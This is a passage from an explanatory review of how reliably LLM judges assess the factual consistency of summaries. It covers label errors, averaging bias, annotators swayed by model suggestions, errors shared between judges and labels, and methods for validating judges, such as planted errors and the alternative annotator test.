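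Subbiah and colleagues therefore merged the three sets of labels, after going through the GPT-4-assisted ones by hand to remove objections that were wrong. In the merged set, 60 of the 96 summaries are inconsistent. Their percentages imply these counts:

| Procedure | Called inconsistent | Inconsistent in the merged labels | Flawed summaries missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence | 35 | 35 | 25 |
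| Researchers, after discussion | 43 | 43 | 17 |
| With GPT-4's suggestions | 65 | 50 | 10 |

The first two procedures show no false alarms because the merged labels include every error they found. Two flawed summaries were caught only by the sentence-by-sentence check, four only by the researchers, and six only by the freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions. The share of summaries labeled consistent fell from 63.5% under the sentence-by-sentence check to 37.5% after merging.

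Labels that miss errors can make an automatic judge look as good as an expert. The best automatic method in the study had ChatGPT split each summary into claims and GPT-4 check them one by one. Against the sentence-by-sentence labels, its balanced accuracy was 67.1%, close to the 68.7% for the researchers' own verdicts. Against the merged labels, the automatic method scored 65.3% and the researchers 85.8%. The researchers' score was bound to rise because their own findings went into the merged labels. Still, the near-tie on the earlier labels would have been a poor reason to replace the researchers with GPT-4.

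### Averaging bias

Annotators may also depart from the strict rule without knowing it. Take a three-sentence summary of the invented Eiffel Tower article: "The Eiffel Tower closed on Monday. Ticket staff had walked out over pay. It will reopen on Tuesday." Give each sentence a 1 if the article supports it and a 0 if it doesn't, and the ratings are 1, 1 and 0. There are two simple ways to combine them:

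strict rule: min(1, 1, 0) = 0

average: (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67

An annotator who applies the strict rule rejects this summary, but one who goes by a general impression may pass it because most of it is right. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested which approach better describes human labels. They called the tendency to pass mostly correct summaries "averaging bias."

They had five open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters rate every sentence in four benchmarks that have only one label per summary. They then correlated the human label with the lowest rating in each summary and with the mean. If the annotators are strict and the judge makes no mistakes, the lowest rating always equals the label, so its correlation is 1. The mean does worse, though not by much. For summaries of M sentences, each with an independent probability p of being supported, its correlation r with the label is given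 by

r² = M × pᴹ⁻¹ / (1 + p + … + pᴹ⁻¹)

With three sentences and p = 0.8, r is 0.89. If the mean matches the labels as well as the lowest rating does, or better, then either the annotators are not strict or the judge makes too many mistakes. These are the correlations, with the lowest rating first and the mean second:

| Judge | AggreFact, CNN and Daily Mail | AggreFact, other texts | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
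|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The mean did better for all five judges on HaluEval and on the "other texts" from AggreFact, and for three of the five on each of the remaining benchmarks. Both uniform results need some caution. The "other texts" include answers to questions and single claims as well as summaries. HaluEval, with 20,000 items, gives by far the most precise figures, but it contains reference summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, some with stray website text. The labels on these summaries may reflect their source more than a check of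 each sentence.

However, the small gaps on the other two benchmarks don't rule out labels that follow the averaging rule. In a simulation of the CNN and Daily Mail set with a perfect judge, the mean's correlation was only 0.03 higher when 60% of the labels followed the rule. For DiverSumm, the two correlations were equal when 40% of the labels did.

#### Could noisy judges explain it?

Suppose the annotators are strict, but the judge wrongly rejects one sentence of a flawless three-sentence summary. The lowest rating drops from 1 to 0, while the mean drops only to 0.67. Such errors would therefore make the mean look better than the lowest rating even if every human label were right.

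Zhang and colleagues answer this objection by calculating the judge error rate at which strict annotators would produce the same pattern. This limit is 17.5% of sentences for the CNN and Daily Mail set and 32.2% for the other AggreFact texts. For DiverSumm and HaluEval, no error rate below 50% would produce the pattern. One of the researchers then labelled the 492 sentences of 100 summaries without seeing the judges' verdicts. Every judge stayed under the limit on every benchmark. The worst case was Llama, which disagreed with the researcher on 28.6% of the usable sentences from the other AggreFact texts.

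This answers the simple form of the objection well, but the calculation assumes that a judge is equally likely to misjudge good and bad sentences, and that its mistakes are independent. Real judges may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. The check on the "other texts" is also limited, because more than half of the sampled sentences were fragments or unclear, leaving only 28.

#### Checking the suspicious summaries

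The researchers also looked for specific wrong labels. They called a summary suspicious if its human label was "faithful" but it contained at least one sentence that all five judges had rejected. An annotator then reviewed those sentences in up to 25 suspicious summaries per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries that were suspicious | Rejected sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|
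| AggreFact, CNN and Daily Mail | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact, other texts | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The numbers are small, and because the annotator labeled only the rejected sentences, they could tell where the judges had objected. Even so, it seems unlikely that most of these errors are imaginary.

This evidence doesn't prove that anyone averaged, though. An annotator who meant to be strict but didn't notice the wrong reopening day would also have passed the Eiffel Tower summary. Overlooking errors can also produce the same correlations, because people are more likely to notice at least one error in a summary with three than in a summary with one. The distinction matters when collecting new labels, because clearer instructions could stop annotators from forgiving errors but wouldn't help them notice more.

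Asking annotators to label each sentence may not be enough either. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on TofuEval and another benchmark with sentence labels, splitting each sentence into about five claims. The mean claim rating beat the lowest one for all five judges on both benchmarks. Annotators had passed one sentence that referred to "Resolution 20-0386" when the source had 21-0386. But a manual check confirmed errors in only 9 of 20 suspicious sentences, so the judges were probably less reliable on these small claims.

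### When annotators see a model's opinion

With GPT-4's suggestions, the freelancers in the StorySumm experiment caught more flawed summaries than anyone else, but they also rejected 15 summaries that the merged labels count as consistent. In one story, Margaret Scott curses the father of the narrator, Hope, who has to live with the result. GPT-4 flagged a summary for calling Hope a victim of the curse. The freelancers agreed, reasoning that the father was its target, although Hope says in the story that Scott "cursed me to this life". Subbiah and colleagues recommend this kind of help for finding as many errors as possible, provided that someone filters the results.

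Experiments on other tasks suggest that seeing a model's labels can strongly influence human annotators. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations by theme. Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators on each excerpt chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When annotators could see GPT-4's labels, the figure was 81% to 87%, even when they were told that the suggestions came from an AI. Annotators who saw the suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster.

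GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when tested against labels that annotators chose without help, and 0.79 against labels they chose with its suggestions highlighted. Agreement between annotators, the usual check on label quality, would not have caught the problem because it also rose. All five annotators chose a label that GPT-4 had suggested in 38% of cases when it was highlighted in advance, compared with 8% when they worked without help. The annotators were labeling themes, which leave more room for opinion than factual errors do, so the effect on summary labels may be smaller.

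In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), eighty crowd workers decided whether claims based on Wikipedia were true, a task with definite answers. The table shows how often they were right, depending on what they saw and whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right answer.

| Shown with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
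| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Workers often said that the wrong explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. The group that saw both the passages and the explanation is closest to a summary annotator, who also has the source. These workers took as long as those who saw only the passages, so they probably read them, but they still did worse when ChatGPT was wrong. The 11-point difference is uncertain because each group had 16 people, but the annotator in the AggreFact audit was in much the same position as these workers.

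Arguments for both answers reduced the harm from wrong explanations but also lost some of the benefit of right ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found a more favourable result with AI answers, half of them wrong, to hard science and mathematics questions. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones, calculated from the reported accuracies. The figures were 75% and about 58% with an explanation defending the answer, and 68% and about 47% with arguments on both sides. Each figure for wrong answers comes from only about 100 decisions, so differences of 5 or 6 points could be chance.

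A larger experiment with 308 people supports the general pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers in a question-answering task, whether those answers were correct or incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was visibly inconsistent.

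### When annotators consult a model themselves

Crowd workers can also paste the task into a chatbot without telling anyone. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed a language model had written. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers use models to produce text.

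These figures concern written answers, and nobody knows how far they apply to people who only click "consistent" or "inconsistent". Checking a long article is tedious enough to tempt people to use a chatbot. The researchers in the survey relied mainly on AI-like style and suspiciously fast work to detect chatbot use, but a yes-or-no label has no writing style, so only speed would be left as a sign.

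Labels copied from a language model could considerably inflate that model's score as a judge. If a third of the labels were copied from the model being tested, and it agreed with the remaining labels 75% of the time, its measured agreement would be 83%. Datasets from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, such as SummEval and the BBC summaries of Maynez and colleagues, are unlikely to have this problem, though their labels may contain other errors.

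## When does high agreement come from shared errors or shortcuts?

A judge and a human rater agree when both give the same wrong verdict, and an agreement score counts that as a success. If the human labels contain many errors, a judge that makes the same errors can outscore a more accurate one. Experiments have shown that language models share many errors with one another, and that judges often accept wrong answers that come with fluent reasoning. Little is known about how often judges make the same errors as the people who label summaries.

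### How a worse judge can rank first

Suppose a human rater and a judge both give yes-or-no verdicts. Let h be the share of items the human gets wrong, j the share the judge gets wrong, and s the share both get wrong. Both are right on 1 − h − j + s of the items and both are wrong on s, so

agreement = 1 − h − j + 2s

The table applies this to labels of which 10% are wrong.

| Judge | Judge's errors | Errors shared with the labels | Agreement |
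|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Better judge, independent errors | 5% | 0.5% | 86% |
| Worse judge, independent errors | 10% | 1% | 82% |
| Worse judge, half its errors shared | 10% | 5% | 90% |
| Worse judge, all its errors shared | 10% | 10% | 100% |

A judge that shares half of its errors with the labels agrees with them as often as a perfect judge does, and one that shares more than half agrees more often. So if 10% of the labels are wrong, any agreement above 90% has to include shared errors. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for the judge in the last row, doesn't correct for shared errors because it subtracts only the agreement expected by chance.

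The errors needn't coincide completely to reverse the ranking. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for pairs of models that works for any two raters:

s = hj + ρ × √(h(1 − h)) × √(j(1 − j))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two raters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. If both raters have a 10% error rate, a correlation of 0.22 raises the worse judge's agreement to 86%, the same as the better judge's.

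A validation experiment can create this kind of overlap by accident. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), an annotator checked whether judges' reasons supported their verdicts. The annotator could see the decisions of the main evaluator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and agreed with it on 91.7% of 120 items (kappa 0.83). Agreement with GPT-4o was lower, at 85.8% (kappa 0.71), and the paper uses this difference to support its choice of Claude. But the paper also warns that seeing Claude's decisions pushes the annotator towards agreement, and treats Claude's kappa as an upper bound. Some of Claude's lead over GPT-4o may therefore come from this bias.

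Choosing the judge with the highest agreement also favours judges that share the majority's view, whether or not that view is correct. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes three examiners of Thai bar-exam essays who gave the same answer 1, 7 and 8 points. An LLM judge that read the question as the strict examiner did would score the answer far below the panel's average, and a developer choosing by agreement would reject that judge.

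### Word overlap

When summaries copy most of an article's wording, a judge could do fairly well by checking whether the words match. Luo and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT relied on word matching, because it accepted nearly all the consistent summaries but missed many inconsistent ones that differed from the article by only a word or two.

The best example is the summary from the first section that dropped "half of" from a sentence about a rental company's income. ChatGPT passed this summary, and a program that counted matching words would give it full marks because all 17 of its words appear in the article in the same order.

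ChatGPT did catch the error when it also saw a correct version. Over 373 such pairs, it picked the right summary 85.2% of the time, slightly more often than people had in an earlier study (83.9%). Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that ChatGPT can detect small differences in meaning. The "half of" pair is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correct version is an unbroken copy of the article's words, so a program that compared word sequences would also have chosen it. But such a program could not have named the missing proportion, as ChatGPT did in its explanation.

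Word overlap may also have inflated one of their main figures. On FRANK, ChatGPT's ratings had a Pearson correlation with human ratings of 0.50 for CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.34 for BBC summaries, but 0.70 for the two groups together. A pooled correlation can exceed the correlation within each group only if the judge and the annotators rate the same group lower on average. BBC summaries in such datasets tend to contain more unsupported material, so a good judge would rate them lower. But a judge that gave lower ratings to every summary whose wording differed from the article's would raise the pooled correlation in the same way, even if it detected no errors.

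None of this evidence separates reliance on word overlap from leniency. SummEdits is a cleaner test because its small edits change a summary's meaning but barely change its word overlap with the source. GPT-4 could hardly have done as well there by matching words, but ChatGPT scored lower, so it is more plausible that it relied on overlap.

### A preference for model-written summaries

Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. In the G-Eval paper, Liu, Iter and colleagues had GPT-4 score news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5. Annotators had already said which summaries they preferred. GPT-4 scored the human summaries higher when annotators had preferred them than when they hadn't. But on average it scored the GPT-3.5 summaries above the human ones regardless of which the annotators had preferred.

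The differences were small, with averages between 3.75 and 4. Liu, Iter and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may apply the same idea of a good summary when it writes and when it judges. They also point out that people hardly agreed on these comparisons (Krippendorff's alpha 0.07), so the human preferences are an unreliable standard. On factual consistency, GPT-3.5's summaries might even deserve higher scores than human-written ones, which more often add background that the article lacks.

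*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) tested self-preference on XSum and CNN/Daily Mail summaries. GPT-4 was at least as prone to it as GPT-3.5, contrary to an earlier result on question answering. Judges can also be biased against their own work. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* compared each model's scores for its own summaries with the scores other models gave them, and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries while Llama 3.1 70B underrated its own.

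Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own summaries, should usually lower agreement with human raters if they label the summaries without a model's help. But the bias can go unnoticed on a benchmark like SummEval, whose summaries come from systems older than today's chatbots. A judge can agree closely with the human ratings there and still be too generous to its own summaries later.

### Wrong answers with convincing reasoning

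In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) studied a different shortcut, using question answering and mathematics rather than summaries. One model answered each question, and the judge then saw either the answer alone or the answer with that model's chain of thought. The judge wrote no reasoning of its own and could reply only "certain" or "uncertain".

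In one test, Qwen3-8B judged Qwen3-32B's answers to 500 factual questions, and 35.6% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% of all the answers when given them alone and 93.6% when given the reasoning too. Its agreement with the truth fell from 54.6% to 41.2%, because the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from about 57% to about 91%.

Stronger judges could sometimes use the reasoning to find mistakes, but not when a strong model had written the reasoning. The table shows each judge's accuracy in assessing answers to factual questions, first without the reasoning and then with it.

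| Judge | Answers by Qwen3-8B | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 75.8% → 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 88.0% → 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 80.4% → 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 90.0% → 55.8% |

With DeepSeek's reasoning in view, GPT-4o went from accepting about 17% of the wrong answers to accepting 87%.

How smoothly the reasoning reads seems to matter a lot. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant facts, such as the freezing point of water, at the start of the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's pass rate dropped from 91.0% to 61.0% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers were the same.

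Reasoning that persuades a judge to accept more answers can raise its accuracy on a test where most answers are correct, even if the judge is no better at spotting errors. Qwen3-8B answered about 94% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. When the same model judged those answers, seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it accepted 99% of the answers, and accepting all of them would have scored 94.0%. On 140 answers to harder problems, half of them wrong, seeing the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%.

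Even a judge that finds an error may not lower the score enough. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares judges with expert graders of students' mathematics, describes two cases in which the judge named the student's key error and still gave too many points.

Giving a factuality judge the summariser's chain of thought may carry a similar risk. This is an inference, because a summary judge can check claims against the source document, while the judges in Tu and colleagues' study had only the question and their prior knowledge.

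### Errors that different models share

If judges from different companies made different mistakes, a second judge would catch many of the first one's errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this on textual entailment, which is close to checking a summary. The judge decides whether a short text supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 items, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people.

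All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, that should have happened less than once. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which Kohli converts into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Models from the same developer were only slightly more alike than models from different developers (about 0.44 versus 0.39), and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found a larger difference, with a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

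Kohli counts a model's verdict as an error when it differs from the human majority, so if the majority is wrong, nine correct models would appear to share an error. About half of the errors on the 51 items were verdicts of "contradiction" where people had chosen another label, so the models may simply apply that label more readily than people do.

Gorbett and colleagues found evidence of shared errors without relying on human labels. They gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share an error. On three datasets, one of them built from an entailment test, this check showed that at least 2% to 11% of the claims two models both accepted were false. According to the labels, the real share was 8% to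 37%.

They also trained simple classifiers to read verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The two models' accuracy mattered at least as much as whether they came from the same family.

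LLM judges can share errors even with a model of a very different design. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. Both graded essays, dialogues and chatbot answers against written criteria. On the 84 items where Jev was most confidently wrong, the other judges gave the same answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). If their errors had been independent, they would have matched it about 50% of the time.

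Many of those items were debatable. Human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 items that several of them had rated. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, the judges share a reasonable reading of incomplete instructions.

Shared errors also distort comparisons between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined using one model as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key for other models. The judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks their correct answers as wrong on questions it got wrong.

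The same problem may occur with summaries. If a summariser misreads the invented Eiffel Tower article as saying that the refunds are for everyone, it will write that in the summary, and a judge that misreads the article the same way will pass the summary.

### Three judges and three law students

In a small legal study, LLM judges agreed with one another more than with human raters. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 assess 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then rated from 1 to 5 how complete each step of its reasoning was compared with the Court's own assessment.

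Krippendorff's alpha among the judges was 0.41, but their individual Spearman correlations with the students' average rating ranged from only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent with "a shared model pattern rather than with human judgment".

The students' ratings are a weak basis for that conclusion, because alpha among the students was just 0.09. They were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all their ratings were 4 or 5, which leaves little variation to agree on. Even an ideal judge can't correlate strongly with an average of such noisy ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, uses a standard formula for this limit. Taking alpha as a rough measure of one student's reliability, it gives

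reliability of the average = 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

highest possible correlation = √0.23 = 0.48

GPT-5.5's 0.33 is respectable against a ceiling of about 0.48, while Claude's 0.16 is still low. The judges' agreement with each other also varied. Their alpha on whether the assessments were concise was 0.08, no better than the students', but all the judges and students ranked the three prompts in the same order for legal reasoning.

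### Do explanations make shared errors more likely?

There is some evidence that having several models reason about the same items makes their errors more similar. When Kohli told the nine judges to use chain of thought, the average correlation between their errors rose from 0.391 to 0.456, and the accuracy of their majority vote fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. The effect on any two judges is modest, since at their original error rate of about 32%, the share of items both get wrong would rise from about 19% to 21%.

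*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports a related effect within a single model. With reasoning turned on, a model's repeated attempts at a problem were more likely to end in the same wrong answer. But the model was also wrong less often, and the set of problems where these matching errors mattered shrank by a factor of 2.7, so reasoning can still be worth using.

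A judge's own reasoning may also lead it to repeat the mistakes of the text it is judging. In *SLMJury* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B judged students' solutions to mathematics problems. On one test set, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 85.5% when its token limit rose from 10 to 8,192. The new errors were concentrated in solutions that began well but ended with a wrong answer, because the judge had followed the student's steps instead of checking the result. But on a test of what pronouns refer to, longer reasoning raised another small judge's accuracy from 71% to 95%.

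However, judges can make the same errors without written reasoning. Jev writes none, yet other judges repeated nearly all of its confident mistakes, and the share hardly changed (97%) when those judges ran at high reasoning effort.

These experiments compare models with models, or a judge with the text in front of it, so none of them tests whether explanations make a judge share more errors with human raters. They could in principle. Chiang and Lee conjecture that asking for an explanation steers a judge towards ratings that are easy to justify. If it does, and people favour the same ratings, agreement would rise whether or not those ratings were right.

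### Do judges share errors with people?

A judge's agreement score is higher when its errors match those in the labels. The two label audits in the previous section couldn't measure this overlap because they didn't recheck items on which the model and the label agreed.

There are indirect reasons to expect some overlap between human and model errors. A changed word in a long article is easy for anyone to miss, and averaging bias could lead both a person and a model to pass a mostly correct summary. Models also make some of the same kinds of mistakes as people on other tasks. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gave 38 models 383 logic problems for which a theory of human reasoning predicts particular wrong answers. The more capable the model, the larger the share of its errors that matched those predictions, though not necessarily the total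 number of such errors. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could make both people and models more or less accurate.

Evidence from summaries points partly the other way. In SummEval, experts and five crowd workers rated the same summaries. Narayanan compared both sets of ratings with those of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The 32-billion-parameter model's consistency ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.605 with the experts' average and 0.025 with the crowd's.

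The crowd workers agreed with one another, with each worker's ratings correlating at 0.63 with the average of the other four. But their ratings depended on the article and hardly at all on which system had written the summary, and the experts' ratings didn't predict them (0.006). The judge did not pick up whatever the workers had in common. Averaged over four qualities, its correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, while its correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06.

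That is evidence against the idea that judges agree with people mainly by making the same careless mistakes, since they would then probably agree at least somewhat with the less careful group. Judges may still share subtler errors with experts. The experts' final ratings also aren't fully independent of one another, because each expert had seen the others' first-round scores.

### When agreement is good evidence of accuracy

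A judge's agreement with the labels can't differ from its true accuracy by more than the labels' error rate, because the share of items where both the judge and the label are wrong can't be larger than the share of wrong labels. If 1% of the labels are wrong and a judge agrees with 95% of them, its accuracy is between 94% and 96%. If 10% are wrong and the judge still agrees with 95%, its accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%.

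Even when the labels are accurate, high agreement can come from a shortcut if the items are easy. A judge that only matches words will be accurate on summaries where every error introduces a new word, but it will miss an error made by dropping "half of" from a claim in the source. If the test includes many errors of this kind, and someone has confirmed them without relying on a model's opinion, a judge that does well on them must be doing something better than matching words.

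Agreement between judges is informative, but less than it would be if their errors were independent. Kohli's nine models were right on 90.9% of the items where they were unanimous, and their majority verdict was right on 63.1% of the rest. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right on practically every unanimous item. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), where models judged answers to riddles, two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, yet people also disagreed more often on the answers that divided the judges. A split between judges is therefore a useful sign that an item needs a closer look, though unanimous verdicts can also be wrong.

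## How can a judge be tested before its verdicts are used?

A judge should be tested on the kind of summary it will check, against labels from people who haven't seen its verdicts. The results should list missed errors and false alarms separately, because a judge can agree with people 95% of the time and still catch few errors. A statistical test from 2025 shows whether a judge could replace one of several human annotators, but not whether those annotators were right. Once a judge is in use, a formula can correct the error rate the judge reports, but the correction can be badly wrong if the new summaries differ from those in the test.

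### Setting the rule and collecting labels

The testers should write down what counts as an error before anyone labels a summary. For factual consistency, they need to state the strict rule and decide whether it counts omissions and true additions, such as the Eiffel Tower's opening date, as errors. Otherwise the judge and the annotators may label a summary differently only because they are following different rules.

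Some summaries remain debatable even under a clear rule, and making raters give a single answer for each can lead testers to choose the wrong judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* compared ways of choosing judges on 11 rating tasks with eight commercial models. Judges chosen by the usual method, which makes raters pick one answer, performed up to 30% worse than judges chosen by a method that lets raters give more than one. Testers could likewise let annotators of summaries mark both verdicts as reasonable.

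The testers also need two separate sets of summaries, one for improving the prompt and one for the final test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires this separation. A prompt revised until it matches certain labels will usually match them better than it matches new ones.

Annotators should label each sentence, or each claim in a long sentence, and a program can then apply the strict rule, so nobody passes a summary because most of it is right. The annotators should not see the judge's verdicts or explanations, which could sway them. Kochelka and colleagues hid the judge's scores and the names of the models that wrote the texts.

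### Planting errors

Planted errors can reveal mistakes that both the judge and the annotators overlook. Testers take thoroughly checked summaries, change one detail in each, as SummEdits did, and mix them with the other summaries being judged. They then know the right verdict even if nobody else notices the error. Some changes, like dropping "half of", should add no new words, so that a judge can't succeed just by checking whether the summary's words appear in the source.

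The annotators can label the same summaries without knowing which ones were altered. If they catch 32 of 40 planted errors, they have probably missed about a fifth of similar errors elsewhere. Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones, so the two kinds need separate scores.

People, rather than a language model, should decide which planted errors to keep. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could find faulty items in grammar benchmarks, where each item is a pair of sentences and only one should be acceptable. On an English benchmark, the models caught 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single human judge caught 47%. Deleting the pairs the models flagged would also have removed some good ones, which tended to be those that models find hard. A model that screens planted errors in summaries may likewise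 discard the errors that models find hardest to detect.

### Checking disagreements, and some agreements

When the judge and a label disagree, someone should reread the source without knowing which verdict came from the judge. They should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the two agree, since both may be wrong.

Suppose a judge disagrees with 60 of 400 labels, and a recheck finds the judge wrong in 35 of those cases. Those errors alone make its error rate 8.75%. The testers then recheck 68 of the 340 agreements, one in five, and find two where the judge and the label are both wrong. This suggests about ten such errors among all 340, which raises the judge's estimated error rate to 45 out of 400, or about 11%. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 17%.

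*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a similar design for tasks other than summaries. A researcher who could not see the labels rechecked 163 items on which at least one of two judges had disagreed with the benchmark, and 20 on which both had agreed with it. Because 20 is a small sample, up to 14% of the labels that both judges agreed with could be wrong even if all 20 had been right.

### Reporting misses and false alarms

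In the grammar experiment, a panel of three language models matched the reference verdicts on 94.9% of the English pairs, while panels of three people matched them on 91.9%. But few of the pairs were faulty, and the models caught only 11% of the faulty ones, while the people caught 46%.

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes the same pattern in a task that did not involve summaries, where language models accepted more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. Yet people who validate judges still rely mostly on raw agreement, according to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026).

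Each rate also needs a confidence interval. If a judge catches 60 of 100 inconsistent summaries, its true catch rate is probably between 50% and 69%. If it catches 12 of 20, the range is 39% to 78%. A random sample of 200 summaries from good summarisers may contain only a few inconsistent ones, so testers will often have to add more.

### Comparing prompts on the same summaries

To find out whether reasoning helps, testers should run the prompts with and without it on the same summaries and look at where the verdicts differ. Suppose the score-only prompt catches 60 of 100 inconsistent summaries and the reasoning-first prompt catches 70. The reasoning-first prompt catches 14 that the other misses and misses 4 that the other catches. The margin of error for the 10-point gain is then

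1.96 × √(14 + 4 − (14 − 4)² / 100) / 100 = 0.08

The gain is therefore probably between 2 and 18 points. If the testers had used different summaries for each prompt, the margin of error would have been about 13 points, and the same gain could have been due to chance.

They also need the same comparison for consistent summaries, because a prompt that only makes the judge stricter will also make it wrongly flag more of those. If a test has several summaries of each article, the confidence interval should account for the similarity between summaries of the same article. One way is to repeatedly sample articles with replacement, keeping each article's summaries together, and measure how much the difference varies across samples.

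### The alternative annotator test

A judge's agreement with people should be measured the same way as people's agreement with one another before the two are compared. Testers often compare the judge with a combined label from several raters, but each rater with only one other rater. This favors the judge, because a combined label is less noisy. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which used programming tasks, judges often seemed to match or beat people under this uneven comparison. When both were measured the same way, people did better overall on all three benchmarks.

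Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that compares the judge and each annotator with the same people. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, and works like this:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, measure how closely the judge matches the remaining annotators, and how closely the absent annotator does. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same answer. For ratings, it is based on the distance from theirs.
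3. Count the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the absent annotator, and the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the annotator's share, because a judge costs less. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Use a statistical test to see whether the judge's share is reliably higher than the reduced share. If so, the judge wins against that annotator.
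6. Repeat for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

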